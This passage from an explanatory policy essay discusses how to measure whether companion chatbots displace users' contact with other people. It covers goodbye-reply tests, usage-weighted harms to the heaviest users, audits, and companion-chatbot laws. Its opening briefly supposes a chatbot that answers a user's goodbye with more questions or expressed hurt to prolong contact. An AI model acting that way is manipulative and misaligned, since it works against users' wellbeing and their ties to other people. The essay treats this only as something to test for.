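Replies to goodbyes are easier to test. The tester writes that it is time for bed and records whether the reply accepts this, asks another question or expresses hurt. The developer can add the share of users who are still writing ten minutes after saying goodbye. Outsiders can use simulated users and ordinary accounts to test how the AI replies to goodbyes and whether it encourages contact with other people. They do not need the developer's permission, but they would not see how real users respond.

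Metrics that are easy to collect would be more useful if researchers checked them against ones that are harder to collect. Phang and colleagues ask whether measures taken from conversations could be linked to longer-term effects on people. For example, a developer could run 20 experiments, each withholding a different feature, and measure both late-night use and contact with people in each. If the features that increase late-night use also consistently reduce contact, late-night use could serve as an early warning when the developer tests a new feature.

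### When the average user is fine and the heaviest are not

An average effect can look reassuring even when a small group loses a great deal. For example, a companion app could slightly increase conversation with other people for most users but reduce it for the 5% who use the app most.

| | Other 95% of users | Heaviest 5% | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day with the app | 10 | 180 | 18.5 |
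| Share of all hours on the app | 51% | 49% | 100% |
| Change in minutes talking with people, per week | +4 | −60 | +0.8 |

The average effect is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−60) = +0.8 minutes a week

and the developer could truthfully report that the app does no harm on average. If it has ten million users, 500,000 of them have each lost an hour a week with other people.

Weighting users by their hours gives a different answer:

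0.51 × 4 + 0.49 × (−60) ≈ −27 minutes a week

The first figure describes the average user, while the second gives more weight to people who use the product for more hours. A company that earns money from hours of use depends heavily on those people, so a report should include both figures.

The heaviest users are hard to study even with a holdout group, because nobody knows which people in the holdout group would have become heavy users. Suppose the heavy users talk with people for 240 minutes a week and would have talked for 300 without the app, while the holdout group averages 420. Comparing the heavy users with the whole holdout group gives a loss of 180 minutes, but the app caused only 60 of them. The other 120 are a selection effect, because the heavy users would have talked with people less than average even without the app.

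Developers can solve this by identifying heavy users before assigning anyone to a group. A developer can take existing users who were in the top 5% by usage last month and ask a random half of them to stop using the AI. Under the same assumptions as the trial in the previous section, detecting a loss of 60 minutes a week would take about 390 people per group, before allowing for drop-out. A trial of 1,000 ordinary users per group would include only about 50 heavy users in each, giving a margin of error for heavy users of around two hours a week. For new users, the developer would have to predict heavy use from what it knew at sign-up, which would be less accurate.

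The trial by MIT and OpenAI gives some reason to look closely at this group. The tenths of participants who used ChatGPT most reported significant declines in contact with family and friends, and the correlation between time on ChatGPT and change in contact was −0.22. But participants chose how much to use it, and those with less contact at the start later used it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. On average, participants also finished the four weeks less lonely and with less social contact than when they began. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the time of year or from answering the same questions twice.

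### Objections to publishing more

The most serious objection is privacy. A record of who talks to a chatbot, when, and about what would be dangerous if it leaked. Anthropic's researchers limited some of their work for this reason. Their 2025 study did not follow individual users, and Sharma and colleagues examined one transcript at a time. These choices protect people, but they prevent researchers from measuring how concentrated social use is among users or how it grows over time.

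OpenAI's study with MIT used software to attach labels such as "seeking support" to each user's internal identifier, and stored the labels but not the conversations. Developers could use such labels to calculate the share of hours that comes from the heaviest 5% of users, or how many people move from practical to social use in a year. The labels are sensitive, so a developer should keep them only briefly and publish only totals for large groups.

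To link usage logs to life offline, a developer could recruit a panel of users who agree to share their usage and keep a diary of whom they see. Such panels can shrink quickly. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses, but when they compared heavy users' answers with their conversations, only about 400 people had both answered and held most of their conversations in English. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had started out on phones. Unlike other researchers, developers can reweight the panel so that its usage matches that of all their users, but the loneliest people may still be reluctant to keep a diary.

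Cost is a weaker objection. The MIT trial paid participants $100 each for completing it, or about $98,000 for 981 people. Paying $300 each to the 4,000 participants in the trial described in the previous section would cost $1.2 million, plus staff. A large developer can afford this, but a start-up with 20,000 users cannot, even though the start-up may offer the more intensive companion. Small companies could share a trial run by a university, or report only the metrics that come from logs and simulated conversations.

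Companies may also object that usage figures are commercial secrets. Total hours and revenue per user probably are, but most of the metrics in the table are shares or differences, which reveal much less. OpenAI has already published the share of its weekly users who show possible attachment. A greater commercial risk is that the first company to report a loss of human contact among its users will look worse than rivals that have not measured it. Common definitions and a common publication date would reduce that risk and make it harder for companies to choose definitions that suit them.

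That leaves the problem of developers grading themselves. OpenAI writes the policy on emotional reliance, trains the model to follow it, builds the test and reports the score. Anthropic uses one version of Claude to grade another. Neither arrangement means the results are wrong, but an outsider has little way of knowing. Several partial remedies already exist:

- OpenAI released the instructions for the classifiers in its MIT study, so others can run them on different conversations.
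- OpenAI and MIT registered their trial's questions and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to emphasise whichever outcome looks best.
- Academic researchers designed and analysed the ChatGPT deactivation trial, although OpenAI helped to pay for it.

Preregistration does not oblige a company to publish. A stronger arrangement would give an outside auditor the random assignments and raw logs, under a contract that requires the auditor to publish the result whatever it is. The auditor should also check how the company defines a session, which accounts it leaves out, and whether the holdout group really lost access. Companies may choose lenient auditors, so it would be better for a regulator or an independent foundation to choose and pay them.

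### What the law requires

Existing laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide, children and making clear that the chatbot is not a person. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

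From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it rises if more users are in danger, if the company detects danger better, or if the service grows. Operators do not have to report hours of use, concentration, or any measure of users' contact with other people.

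New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law defines a companion partly by its simulation of a human relationship, but it does not require operators to find out what happens to users' relationships with other people or to publish regular reports.

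In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked broader questions. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such an order can reveal whether a company has looked for displacement, but it is a single inquiry, and companies' answers are not automatically public.

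The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers what they need. It lets approved researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It also requires those services to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act does not mention displacement of human contact, but a researcher could reasonably argue that such displacement is a risk to well-being.

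The rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a smaller companion app is exempt however many hours its users spend on it. The rule also gives access only to data that a company already holds. A researcher could request session lengths and the results of past experiments, but not the time users spent with their families, unless the company had asked users about this. To make those figures available, a law would have to require large developers to measure human contact in a randomised trial and publish the results for their heaviest users as well as the average.
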